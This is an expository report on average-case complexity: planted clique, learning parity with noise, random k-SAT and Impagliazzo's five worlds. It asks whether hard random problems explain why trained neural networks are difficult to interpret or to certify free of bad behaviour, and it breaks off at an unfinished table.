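# Computational problems that are hard on random instances, and whether trained neural networks resemble them

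## What it means for a random problem to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how much time or memory any program needs to solve a given problem. Its best-known results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest possible input. Average-case complexity, a smaller field, studies inputs drawn at random. For many random problems, nobody has found a fast method that works on typical inputs, even though no one designed those inputs to be hard. Artificial neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set by an automatic training procedure. Anyone with the file can inspect every weight and still not know how the network arrives at its answers, possibly because working this out resembles solving a hard random problem.

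### Fast, slow and typical

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching the whole Facebook friendship graph for 300 users who are all friends with one another. The general task is a problem, and the particular graph is an instance of it. Checking a proposed group is quick, since 300 people make only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly make up the class NP, and those it can also solve quickly make up the class P.

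An algorithm solves a problem quickly, or efficiently, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size n. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial time lies between the two, with an exponent that grows only as fast as a power of log n.

| Number of steps | At n = 1,024 | At a billion steps a second | Effect of doubling n |
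|---|---|---|---|
| n³ (polynomial) | about 10⁹ | about a second | 8 times the steps |
| n^(log₂ n) (quasi-polynomial) | about 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years | 2 million times the steps |
| 2ⁿ (exponential) | about 10³⁰⁸ | about 10²⁹² years | 10³⁰⁸ times the steps |

These classes describe how running time grows with n, so they can be a poor guide to running time at any one size. At n = 64, the quasi-polynomial algorithm in the table finishes in about a minute, while an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would not finish in any practical amount of time.

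Worst-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, perhaps very rare ones. Average-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances from a stated probability distribution. A problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. For example, finding the largest clique (a group of vertices that are all connected to each other) in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. But Wein (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that fast algorithms can find a clique added to a random graph if the clique is large enough.

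Mean running time is a poor measure of average difficulty because a polynomial increase in running time can make the mean exponential. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, considers an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on one in every 2ⁿ instances of size n, and n steps on the rest. Its mean is about n. If a second routine then takes the square of that time, the mean exceeds 2ⁿ. Leonid Levin, who founded the theory of average-case complexity, avoided this flaw with a definition that allows more time as the permitted failure rate falls. In Impagliazzo's version, a problem is easy on average if some algorithm, given an instance and a tolerance δ, never gives a wrong answer, gives up on at most a fraction δ of instances, and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

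A problem can fail to be easy on average without being hard in any strong sense. If every efficient algorithm failed on one instance in a hundred, the problem would not count as easy on average, even though the other 99 might be simple to solve. Researchers make a stronger conjecture about the random problems in this report, that every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances.

### Planted and null instances

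Much of the work on random problems compares two distributions. In the planted clique problem, a null instance is a purely random graph, in which each pair of vertices is connected independently with probability 1/2. A planted instance starts as the same kind of random graph, but a secret group of k vertices is then chosen at random and every pair in the group is connected.

Detection means deciding which distribution a graph came from. An algorithm succeeds at it, in the strong sense, if the probabilities of both kinds of error shrink to zero as the graphs grow. In search, which Wein calls recovery, the algorithm is given a planted graph and must identify the k vertices of the planted clique. In refutation, the algorithm outputs either NO or MAYBE. It must output NO on nearly all null graphs but never on a graph that contains a clique of size k, however rare that graph is, so a NO proves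 that the graph has no such clique.

For sizes k at which null graphs almost never contain such a clique, a method for search gives a method for detection, because we can run it and check whether the vertices it names are all connected to one another. A method for refutation also gives one for detection, because it has to output MAYBE on every planted graph. In general, a method for search doesn't give one for refutation, or vice versa, and the two tasks can differ in difficulty. Wein's example is a random graph in which every vertex has d neighbours, with a planted colouring that uses k colours and never gives two neighbours the same one. For large k, detection and partial search become easy once d exceeds k², but refutation becomes easy only once d exceeds 4k². The difference matters for neural networks because finding a bad behaviour in a network is a search task, while certifying that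 it has none is a refutation task.

In many planted problems, the secret is determined by far less data than any known efficient algorithm needs to find it. The range between these two amounts is called a statistical-computational gap. In *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues describe gaps in which efficient algorithms need orders of magnitude more data than an unlimited search would, and say that researchers conjecture gaps for dozens of important estimation problems.

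The hardness of these random problems is conjectured, not proved. A proof that no efficient algorithm can solve some random problem in NP would also prove that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question as of Fortnow's post of 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that the classes differ but expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or by machines. Even assuming that P ≠ NP, nobody knows how to derive the hardness of planted clique and its relatives. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) describes a theory that had its foundations in place but lacked the techniques to deal with natural problems and distributions. Wein (2025) lists several substitutes for NP-hardness and finds none quite as satisfying. Respected conjectures in this area can also fail. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts the failure that year of the Exponential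 Time Hypothesis, a stronger relative of P ≠ NP.

### Five possible worlds

Cryptography depends on problems that are hard on typical instances, but whether such problems exist and whether cryptography is possible are separate questions. Impagliazzo distinguished them by describing five possible worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians had proved. He illustrated the worlds with Professor Grouse, the schoolteacher who asked the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, only for Gauss to finish quickly. Grouse wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can later show to the class.

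In Algorithmica, P equals NP or something nearly as good is true, and Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it. In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding one is intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day. In Pessiland, hard instances are plentiful and Grouse can give Gauss one whenever he likes, but Grouse cannot solve it either. In Minicrypt, Grouse can make hard problems together with their answers, so he can give Gauss problems that only Grouse can solve. In Cryptomania, public-key cryptography is possible, so Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree on such a problem by talking aloud in front of Gauss, who hears everything and still cannot solve it.

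One-way functions exist in Minicrypt but not in Pessiland. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly but cannot quickly invert it on typical outputs. Generating hard instances along with their solutions requires a one-way function. Suppose Grouse has a procedure that tosses coins and prints a hard instance with its solution, and consider the function that takes the coin tosses and returns only the instance. If there are no one-way functions, Gauss can invert this function. He finds coin tosses that would have produced the instance, repeats Grouse's procedure with them, and reads off a solution. Conversely, anyone with a one-way function f can choose x, compute y = f(x), and pose the problem of finding an input that gives y.

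Nobody knows whether the real world is Pessiland, but theorists can build a mathematical model of it. *Quantum Pessiland* (Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2026) reviews a construction by Wee that begins with a random permutation π of the strings of each length. Programs can query an oracle that reveals only whether π(u) = v for a pair they submit. For a random v of length n, exactly one u passes this check, and a program can do little better than guess among the 2ⁿ candidates, so typical instances are hard. Choosing u first does not make it easier to produce a solved instance, because finding the matching v takes just as much guessing. A second oracle removes all other sources of difficulty by solving every problem in a very large class. In this model, NP has hard typical instances, but one-way functions do not exist. The model shows that a proof leading from average-case hardness to cryptography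 would need methods that fail in the presence of oracles, but it is not evidence about whether the real world is Pessiland.

Heuristica has not been ruled out either. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a central open question whether worst-case hardness in NP leads to average-case hardness. The best result it cites, by Hirahara, concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that contains NP. If the whole family is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is only a little better than exponential.

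In discussing Heuristica, Impagliazzo pointed out that an algorithm may work on most circuits and still be useless to a chip designer, who cares about the smallest circuits that do a given job. Those circuits are found by a long search and may not resemble typical ones. Trained networks are also found by a long search, so results about simple random distributions, whether they show that problems are easy or hard, do not automatically apply to them.

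### Three ways for nobody to be hiding anything

The claim that nobody is hiding anything can mean that the instance has a random secret no one tried to conceal, that it has no secret, or that no one designed it.

In planted clique, the person who makes an instance draws a secret at random and inserts it without doing anything more to hide it. The same is true of learning parity with noise, the task of recovering a hidden string of bits from random equations, some of which have the wrong answer. If search on such instances is hard, that person can generate hard problems with known solutions, as Grouse wanted, and one-way functions exist. Hard planted problems of this kind therefore cannot occur in Pessiland. Cryptographers want more of them because, as Bresler and colleagues explain, when a problem is hard on average, a random instance will do and nobody has to search for a hard one.

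In random constraint satisfaction problems such as random k-SAT, the sampler draws many constraints on a set of variables, and the task is to find values that satisfy them. The sampler doesn't hide a solution in the problem, so nobody knows one in advance, and there may be a great many or none. Bresler and colleagues use this difference to separate random optimisation problems of this sort from planted ones. The random problems could be hard even in Pessiland, a hypothetical world without cryptography.

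A person chose the distribution in both of these cases. Wein assumes an analyst who knows the distribution completely, including its parameters. The typical examples are also highly symmetric, in that relabeling the vertices of a planted-clique graph, for instance, doesn't change the distribution. Trained networks don't come from a distribution that someone chose. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, which measures how badly the network does. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so nobody picks their final values.

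Ordinary trained networks are instances without a designer, the case that complexity theory covers least. Impagliazzo complained in 1995 that the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterise, so analysis of "nice" ones misses the real difficulty. Networks resemble planted instances in that training puts regularities of the data into the weights, but no one inserted a known secret and kept a copy. A developer may have kept the training record (the initial weights, the order of the data and the intermediate weights), which determines the final network just as Grouse's coin tosses determined the problem. It is far less clear that this record also reveals the answers to questions about the network, because training, unlike Grouse's procedure, does not output a solution.

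### The argument about trained networks

With these distinctions in place, the argument from random problems to neural networks can take an explicit form.

1. For some probability distributions, every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances.
2. No adversary made those instances hard; drawing them at random was enough.
3. For the questions that people care about, the weights of a trained network are like a draw from such a distribution.
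4. Those questions may therefore be intractable, even when nobody has obfuscated the network.

Most complexity theorists would accept the first premise as a conjecture, and the second is true of the random problems by construction. The dispute is over the third premise. "Like" has to mean similar enough that the hardness carries over, and hardness depends on the details. For example, finding a planted clique goes from apparently intractable to easy as the clique grows. A defender of the premise has to say which question about the network they mean, which random problem the network resembles, and which range of that problem's parameters it falls in. An opponent has to show more than that the weights are not random, because nonrandom weights may still be hard to read. Fortnow cautions in his post against moving too quickly from general hardness to particular cases, since P ≠ NP could be true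 even if programs work well on the problems people care about.

Superposition makes the third premise more plausible. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. At each stage of its computation, the network's state is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature can correspond to a direction in that space. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but more features fit if their directions may overlap. For example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring along each of the other two gives −½, which the network can remove by discarding negative values. When two features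 are active, each one's measurement gives ½ instead of 1, and when all three are active, they cancel. Superposition therefore works when features are seldom active together. High-dimensional space has much more room than the plane, since two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.01, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Someone studying the network sees the mixtures but has no list of the directions. Finding them looks like a search problem with a planted solution, though some such problems are easy, and the difficulty here depends on how many features there are and how rarely they are active.

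The case against the premise begins with the low loss that training achieves. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. A trained network's loss on its training data is so much lower than a random network's that it is also too surprising to be chance. The trained network should therefore contain structure that accounts for the low loss, and in that respect it is unlike a typical random network. The explanation the organisation has in mind is a description of that structure that other programs can use, even if a person could not follow it. The post reports that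 researchers disagree about the underlying intuition, and it offers a formal conjecture about circuits to make the disagreement precise.

One can doubt this position without appealing to random hard problems. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked at the organisation from October 2023 to January 2025, calls the principle dubious but somewhat plausible, and treats finding the explanations efficiently as the more serious problem. Random problems can pose the same difficulty. Every planted graph contains a short and complete explanation of why it has a clique of size k, namely the list of the clique's k vertices, but for small enough k no known efficient algorithm finds it.

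## Random problems with a secret that nobody tried to conceal

Learning parity with noise (LPN) and planted clique are the standard examples of problems with a randomly drawn secret. Each is easy for some parameters and apparently intractable for others, so a claim that one is hard is always about a particular noise rate, number of samples or clique size.

### Learning parity with noise

The secret in LPN is a string s of n random bits. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string x and a label bit equal to ⟨s,x⟩ + e mod 2. Here ⟨s,x⟩ is the number of positions in which s and x both have a 1, and "mod 2" reduces the total to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. The noise bit e is 1 with probability η, the noise rate, and 0 otherwise. If s is 1011 and x is 0110, the strings share a single 1, so the label is 1 when e is 0 and 0 when e is 1. The search task is to find s. In null samples, the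 labels are coin tosses.

Without noise, school algebra is enough to find s. Each sample is a linear equation in the unknown bits of s, and adding two true equations gives another true equation. For example, adding the samples 110 and 010 gives the string 100, so the sum of their labels is the first bit of s. Gaussian elimination combines equations this way until each contains a single unknown, which takes only slightly more than n samples and roughly n³ steps.

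Noise makes elimination fail because errors accumulate as labels are added together. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) shows that, at noise rate η, the sum of t labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ᵗ. At a noise rate of 1/8, the sum of two labels is correct 78 per cent of the time, the sum of four 66 per cent and the sum of sixteen 50.5 per cent. With n = 512, elimination typically adds about 256 labels to isolate one bit of s, and the result is correct with probability about ½ + 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

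Another approach is to keep drawing 512 new samples, solving them for the secret and testing the answer on further samples, until all 512 happen to be clean. The chance of that is (7/8)⁵¹², or about 2⁻⁹⁹, so it would take about 2⁹⁹ attempts, or 20 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. Just 1,500 samples are enough to identify the secret, since it agrees with about 1,310 of the labels and almost certainly no other string agrees with as many. But the obvious way to find that string is to try all 2⁵¹² possibilities.

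### Keeping the sums short

The BKW algorithm of Blum and his co-authors draws far more samples than are needed to determine s, so that it can isolate a bit of s by adding together only a few of them.

1. Divide the n positions into a blocks of b bits each, and draw about a·2ᵇ samples.
2. Group the samples by the contents of their last block, which makes at most 2ᵇ groups. In each group, pick one sample at random, add it to all the others (strings and labels alike), and discard it. Samples in a group agree on the last block, so that block is now zero in every sum.
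3. Repeat this on the next block to the left, and so on until only the first block contains any 1s. Each round doubles the number of original samples in a sum, so the final strings are sums of 2^(a−1) samples.
4. Look for the string 100…0. About 2ᵇ strings remain and each is a random choice from 2ᵇ possibilities, so the string turns up about 63 per cent of the time. Its label is a noisy copy of the first bit of s.
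5. Repeat with new samples, take a majority vote, and then treat the other bits of s in the same way.

The procedure chooses what to add without using the labels, so the errors remain independent and the formula above applies. Using more blocks makes each block shorter, which reduces the number of samples needed per vote, but it also makes the sums longer and the votes less reliable. Blum and colleagues balance these effects by using a = ½ log₂ n blocks of length b = 2n/log₂ n. Each sum then contains about √n/2 samples, the number of votes is exponential only in √n, and the algorithm runs in time 2^O(n/log n).

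That is barely below exponential, and at n = 512 the gain disappears. With a noise rate of 1/8, the best choice is about six blocks of 86 bits. Each vote then takes about 2⁸⁹ samples and is right with probability 0.50005. The original BKW algorithm therefore needs about 2¹¹⁵ samples, compared with about 2¹⁰⁸ for the method of lucky draws, and BKW does better only for larger n.

Much shorter sums usually exist among the samples, but nobody knows how to find them quickly. Blum and colleagues point out that a method for finding sums within a constant factor of the shortest would reduce the running time to 2^O(√n). Vadim Lyubashevsky found a variant of BKW that uses only n^(1+γ) samples, for any small constant γ. It makes extra samples by adding together small random groups of the original ones, and takes time 2^O(n/log log n). BKW and this variant are still the state of the art after more than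 20 years, according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026).

Kothari and colleagues later gave the first nontrivial algorithm for refutation, which means certifying that no string satisfies much more than half of the equations. Its running times match those of the two search algorithms. BKW's sums are not enough for refutation, because they can look random even when the system has a good solution. The new algorithm instead splits the groups into smaller ones of equal size and adds every pair of equations within each, which guarantees that a good solution to the original equations would have a detectable effect on the final ones.

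### Less noise and shorter equations

A clean draw takes about e^(ηn) attempts on average, so clean draws become more frequent as the noise rate η falls. At η = 1/n, 37 per cent of draws are clean and the problem is easy. At η = 1/√n, a clean draw takes about e^√n attempts. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) gives the best known running time as e^Θ(ηn) when η is well below 1/log n, and as BKW's time at higher noise rates. Researchers conjecture that LPN remains hard even at η of order log² n/n, where waiting for a clean draw gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The transition from easy to apparently hard therefore happens within a narrow band of noise rates just above 1/n.

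In another variant, called noisy k-XOR or sparse LPN, each equation involves only k of the n unknown bits, where k is a small number such as 3. If two equations involve the same k bits, their correct labels are identical, so their noisy labels agree more often than chance. By the birthday paradox, such pairs appear once there are about n^(k/2) equations. For k = 3 and n = 10,000 that is a million equations, although a few tens of thousands already determine the secret when the noise is low. Below n^(k/2), known algorithms can use fewer equations by running longer. Mao's algorithm runs in time about n^D and needs fewer equations by a factor of D^(k/2−1).

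More methods become available when the noise is low and the equations are short. Bangachev (2026) collects them in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*. They all search for a small set of equations whose unknowns cancel, so that without noise the labels would sum to zero. Suppose k = 5 and η = n^(−0.7). Finding coincidences requires n^2.5 samples. Another method keeps only the equations whose unknowns all lie among some chosen n^0.7 bits and applies elimination to those, which takes slightly more than n^2.2 samples. Bangachev's own method keeps the equations with exactly two unknowns outside the chosen bits. These equations behave like the edges of a graph, in which cycles are easy to find, and adding the equations around a cycle cancels the outside unknowns. This lowers the requirement to slightly more than n^1.9 samples. With n^1.8 samples, an algorithm that Mao describes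 takes about e^(n^0.1) time, more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Bangachev leaves open which of the remaining combinations of noise and sample size are easy, and whether every efficient method must find cancelling sets.

### A clique among a million vertices

In a random graph with n = 1,000,000 vertices, where each pair is connected with probability 1/2, the largest natural clique has about 33 vertices. The expected number of cliques with k vertices is the number of k-vertex groups multiplied by 2^(−k(k−1)/2), the probability that all the pairs in one group are connected. This is about 130 for k = 33 and 0.0004 for k = 34. The usual formula for the largest clique, 2 log₂ n, gives 40 because it leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size.

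Finding a clique of 33 is difficult. *Revisiting the Challenges of MaxClique* (2018) describes the simplest approach, a greedy search that picks any vertex, discards every vertex not connected to it, and repeats with those that remain. Each step removes about half the remaining vertices, and a million can be halved about 20 times, so the search stops at a clique of about 20. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) recounts that Richard Karp analysed a simple method of this kind in 1976 and challenged others to beat it by a constant factor in polynomial time, which nobody has done. The best progress on the running time is in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), which starts from random greedy cliques and tries to extend them. For cliques of size (1 + η) log₂ n, where η is now the fraction by which they exceed the greedy size, this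 takes time of about n^(½η² log₂ n), compared with n^(½ log₂ n) for exhaustive methods. Ignoring lower-order terms, that reduces the work for a clique of 30 in the million-vertex graph from 10⁶⁰ steps to 10¹⁵.

A clique of 100 vertices planted in a random graph of n = 1,000,000 vertices is three times the size of any that occurs naturally, so it is almost certainly the unique largest clique and the graph determines it completely. Yet no known polynomial-time method finds planted cliques unless their size is at least of the order of √n, which is 1,000 here.

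Two simple methods show where the square root comes from. The first counts each vertex's neighbours. In a random graph with n = 1,000,000 vertices, a typical vertex has 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500, or √n/2. Planting a clique of k vertices connects each member to all the others, but about half of those were already its neighbours, so its count rises by about k/2. At k = 100 the gain is 50, a tenth of a standard deviation. At k = 1,000 the gain is a full standard deviation, but about 160,000 vertices outside the clique exceed the average by at least that much by chance. The clique needs roughly 9,000 members before every member has more neighbours than every other vertex. In general, this requires k to be at least a constant times √(n log n).

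The spectral method combines weak evidence from many vertices. It uses a matrix with +1 for each connected pair and −1 for each unconnected pair, and gives each vertex a score, with the squares of the scores adding up to 1. Each pair's ±1 is multiplied by the scores of its two vertices, and the results are added up, counting each pair in both orders. The scores that maximize this total form the matrix's leading eigenvector, which a computer can find quickly. Equal scores on the k clique members and zero elsewhere give a total of about k, but scores fitted to the chance patterns in a purely random graph reach 2√n, or 2,000. Once k exceeds √n, the clique and the chance patterns together contribute enough to the total that the best scores correlate with clique membership. When k is well below √n, the best scores fit the chance patterns and are almost unrelated to the clique.

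The version in *Finding a Large Hidden Clique in a Random Graph* (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, 1998) uses 0 for unconnected pairs. The first eigenvector then reflects only the graph's average density, so the method uses the second. When the clique size k is at least 10√n, the k vertices with the largest scores include at least five-sixths of the clique. A second pass keeps every vertex connected to at least three-quarters of those k vertices. Every clique member meets this threshold, and no other vertex does, because the others are connected to at most about two-thirds of the k vertices.

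Alon and colleagues also showed how to find smaller cliques that are still of order √n. The method is to guess a few members and keep only the vertices connected to all of them. Each correct guess halves the graph and leaves the clique almost intact. For a clique of 250, four correct guesses leave about 62,500 vertices, the square root of which is 250. Random guessing gets four members right about once in 10¹⁴ tries, which is large but still polynomial in n. For a clique of 100, it takes about seven guesses and 10²⁸ tries. If k is n^0.4 or any smaller power of n, the number of guesses has to grow with log n, and the running time becomes quasi-polynomial.

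Exhaustive search is quasi-polynomial too. It starts from single vertices, extends every clique in every possible way, and stops when it finds a clique too large to be natural. Nearly all of that clique's vertices must be planted. The million-vertex graph contains about 10⁴⁷ natural cliques of all sizes, so the search is infeasible in practice. But planted clique is asymptotically much easier than LPN, because the exponent in its running time grows like a power of log n, while LPN's grows almost like n.

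*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, September 2026) lowers the clique size that polynomial-time algorithms can handle at the √n scale. The method counts small patterns of connections using the same +1 and −1 values. For each placement of a pattern in the graph, it multiplies the values along the pattern's edges, then adds up the products over all placements. In a null graph the products average zero, while inside a clique each product is 1. Using only patterns without cycles reproduces an earlier message-passing algorithm that works down to 0.61√n. Allowing cycles but keeping the patterns nearly tree-like works down to 0.332√n, and these patterns can still be counted quickly. The table applies the paper's running-time exponents to n = 1,000,000. An exponent of 2 means time proportional to n², roughly the time it takes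 to read the graph.

| Planted clique | Best earlier exponent | Exponent in Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 607 vertices | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

The exponents keep rising as the clique shrinks relative to √n, so the conjectured barrier has not moved. Kunisky and Mao use the conjecture to infer that some richer families of patterns must be intractable to count, because counting them would make it possible to detect far smaller cliques.

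Even when k is below √n, counting connections detects a planted clique slightly better than chance, because the clique adds about k²/4 connections to the graph. At k = 100, it adds about 2,500, while the standard deviation of the count is about 350,000, so a test based on the count is right about 50.14 per cent of the time. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that an efficient test could do substantially better only if the search conjecture is false.

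### Whether planting a secret is already design

These problems are examples of hardness that nobody designed, even though a person wrote the program that plants the secret, because the program doesn't search the random graph for a good hiding place or disguise the extra connections afterwards. LPN needn't involve any wish for secrecy. Blum and colleagues note that it is the same problem as decoding a message sent in a random linear code over a noisy channel, where s is the message and the labels are what arrives. The sender wants the receiver to understand the message, and the noise has no purpose, but the receiver still has no efficient way to recover it. Engineers who want readable messages therefore have to design codes with special structure.

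The surrounding randomness makes the secret hard to find, and removing some of it can make the problem easy. LPN is easy without noise, and planted clique is easy if the background graph is sparse. In a graph with a million vertices and a connection probability of 1/1,000, the largest cliques that occur by chance have about four vertices, so a planted clique of ten stands out. *How to hide a clique?* (Feige and Grinberg, 2020) proves that in sparse graphs of this kind, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest clique whatever its size, even if an adversary chose where to plant the clique.

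Feige and Grinberg's adversary has unlimited computing power, sees the whole random graph, and picks the k vertices to connect. With connection probability 1/2, this deliberate concealment makes the problem surprisingly little harder than random planting does at the √n scale. The adversary can defeat the standard algorithm, for instance by planting the clique among the common neighbours of a small set of vertices, so that the largest clique differs slightly from the planted one. Feige and Grinberg repair the algorithm so that it works for every k above any fixed fraction of √n.

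The difficulty of finding a planted independent set, a group of vertices with no connections between them, depends heavily on whether the set was chosen at random or by an adversary. One example is a random graph with a million vertices, a connection probability of 1/1,000 and a planted independent set of 500,000. If the set is random, its members have about 500 neighbours each and all other vertices have about 1,000, so counting neighbours is enough to find it. If an adversary chooses the set, no polynomial-time algorithm can find any independent set of that size unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. Random planting therefore hides a set only weakly, and sometimes not at all. This makes the apparent difficulty of finding small cliques planted at random more relevant to objects that nobody designed.

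Planting a solution can even have almost no effect on the difficulty. In *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives*, Alston and Wo (2017) consider planted cliques somewhat smaller than the largest natural ones. They outline a proof that an efficient algorithm for finding cliques a constant factor larger than the greedy size in such graphs would also find them in graphs with nothing planted. So if no efficient algorithm can meet Karp's challenge, planting a clique of this size doesn't make the task feasible.

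Hirahara and Shimizu prove that the planted clique conjecture is equivalent to a claim about worst-case instances, which doesn't depend on how the graph was produced. The claim is that every efficient algorithm fails on some graph that contains a large clique and is otherwise nearly incompressible. Incompressible means that no program much shorter than the graph can print it. This condition is a concern for the analogy with neural networks, since a trained network may contain many other regularities that an algorithm could exploit.

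Cryptographers use these distributions on purpose. Kothari and colleagues list pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption and message authentication among the applications of LPN. The planted clique sampler is also a candidate one-way function, with its random choices as input and the graph as output. These uses need only the random distribution, but public-key encryption also needs a trapdoor, a shortcut that the key's owner has and nobody else can find. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds such a scheme by transforming a graph in several steps into a system of sparse equations, which is then used to encrypt messages. The scheme also relies on the assumption that noisy sparse equations are hard to solve when every small group of them involves many different unknowns. Whether the planted clique assumption is enough by itself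 is still open.

Cryptographers deliberately engineer the trapdoor, but the basic hardness comes from sampling. Their interest in these problems is some evidence that the problems are hard, since it gives people a reason to look for attacks. It does not show that hardness is common among objects that nobody chose for being hard. Cryptographers select the noise rate and the clique size to fall in the range that appears hard, and a small departure from a well-studied distribution can make a scheme insecure. Ghosal and colleagues mention an encryption scheme inspired by the problem of finding a planted clique in a modified random graph. Later researchers broke it with a polynomial-time attack that recovers the key. Training does not select a network's weights for hardness in this way, so they could fall in either the hard range or the easy one.

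## Random problems with no secret at all

The main problems with no planted solution are random constraint satisfaction and finding large cliques in a plain random graph. In one respect they are closer to a trained network than LPN and planted clique are, because nobody knows the answer at the start.

### Random k-SAT and its threshold

A k-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each containing k literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true, and it solves the formula if it satisfies every clause. For example, "x₁ or not x₅ or x₈" excludes only the assignments in which x₁ is false, x₅ is true and x₈ is false. In random k-SAT, the sampler picks the variables of each clause at random and negates each with probability 1/2. The most important parameter is the clause density m/n,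 the number of clauses per variable.

Any one assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 1 − 2^(−k), so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ(1 − 2^(−k))^m. For k = 3, this number shrinks towards zero once the density exceeds 5.19, and almost no formula beyond that point has a solution. The actual threshold is lower, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions inflate the mean. At n = 1,000 and a density of 4.267, the mean is about 10⁵³, although roughly half the formulas have no solution.

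The value for k = 3 comes from a calculation in statistical physics that nobody has made rigorous. For large k, mathematicians have proved that a sharp threshold exists. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) gives its position as 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, plus a term that vanishes as k grows. The best algorithm with a proof of success is Fix, which Amin Coja-Oghlan introduced in *A better algorithm for random k-SAT* (2009). It finds solutions up to about 2^k ln k/k clauses per variable. For k = 10, the formulas put the limit for solutions to exist at about 709 clauses per variable and the limit for Fix to find them at about 236. Both formulas are approximations for large k, so these figures only indicate the scale of the gap. The ratio of the first limit to the second is about 3 at k = 10 and 15 at k = 100.

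Researchers have made opposite conjectures about this gap. *Average-Case Complexity* (2006) reports a conjecture that efficient algorithms exist up to the threshold, while *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (2023) reports the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds beyond 2^k ln k/k.

### How close to the threshold solvers get

For k = 3, the gap almost disappears in experiments. *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition* (Mu and Hoos, 2015) timed two kinds of solver on formulas at the threshold. One kind, complete solvers, either finds a solution or proves that there is none. The complete solver kcnfs took a median of 0.04 seconds at 200 variables, 28 seconds at 400 and 65 minutes at 550. Its time doubled about every 21 variables, and at that rate it would take 270 years at 1,000 variables. Complete solvers were only a constant factor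 faster on formulas with solutions than on those without.

The other kind, local search, can find solutions but cannot prove that none exists. WalkSAT, for example, starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables, often the one whose flip would break the fewest other clauses. It took a median of 0.385 seconds at 1,000 variables, and its running time grew roughly as n^3.2. So the exponential growth on satisfiable formulas came from the complete solvers' method rather than from the formulas.

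This polynomial trend may not continue to much larger formulas. Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, measured where local search stops working as n grows. They mainly studied simulated annealing, which tries flipping random variables and accepts some flips that violate more clauses, but fewer as the run proceeds. Its success rate rises with n below a critical density and falls with n above it. The critical density is about 4.045 when the allowed running time grows like n² and 4.11 when it grows like n³, and n⁴ brings no further improvement.

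Survey propagation, a message-passing method from physics, gets closer to the threshold. It relies on a prediction that solutions near the threshold form a huge number of separate clusters. For each clause and each variable in it, the program estimates the fraction of clusters in which that variable alone satisfies the clause. These estimates depend on one another, so the program recomputes them until they stop changing. It then fixes the variables most strongly biased towards one value, simplifies the formula and repeats. Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2015), in *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems*, added a step that releases fixed variables whose bias has since weakened. Their program solved formulas with a million variables, and extrapolating from the results suggests it would succeed right up to the threshold.

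| Method, for k = 3 | Highest density for large n | Growth of running time |
|---|---|---|
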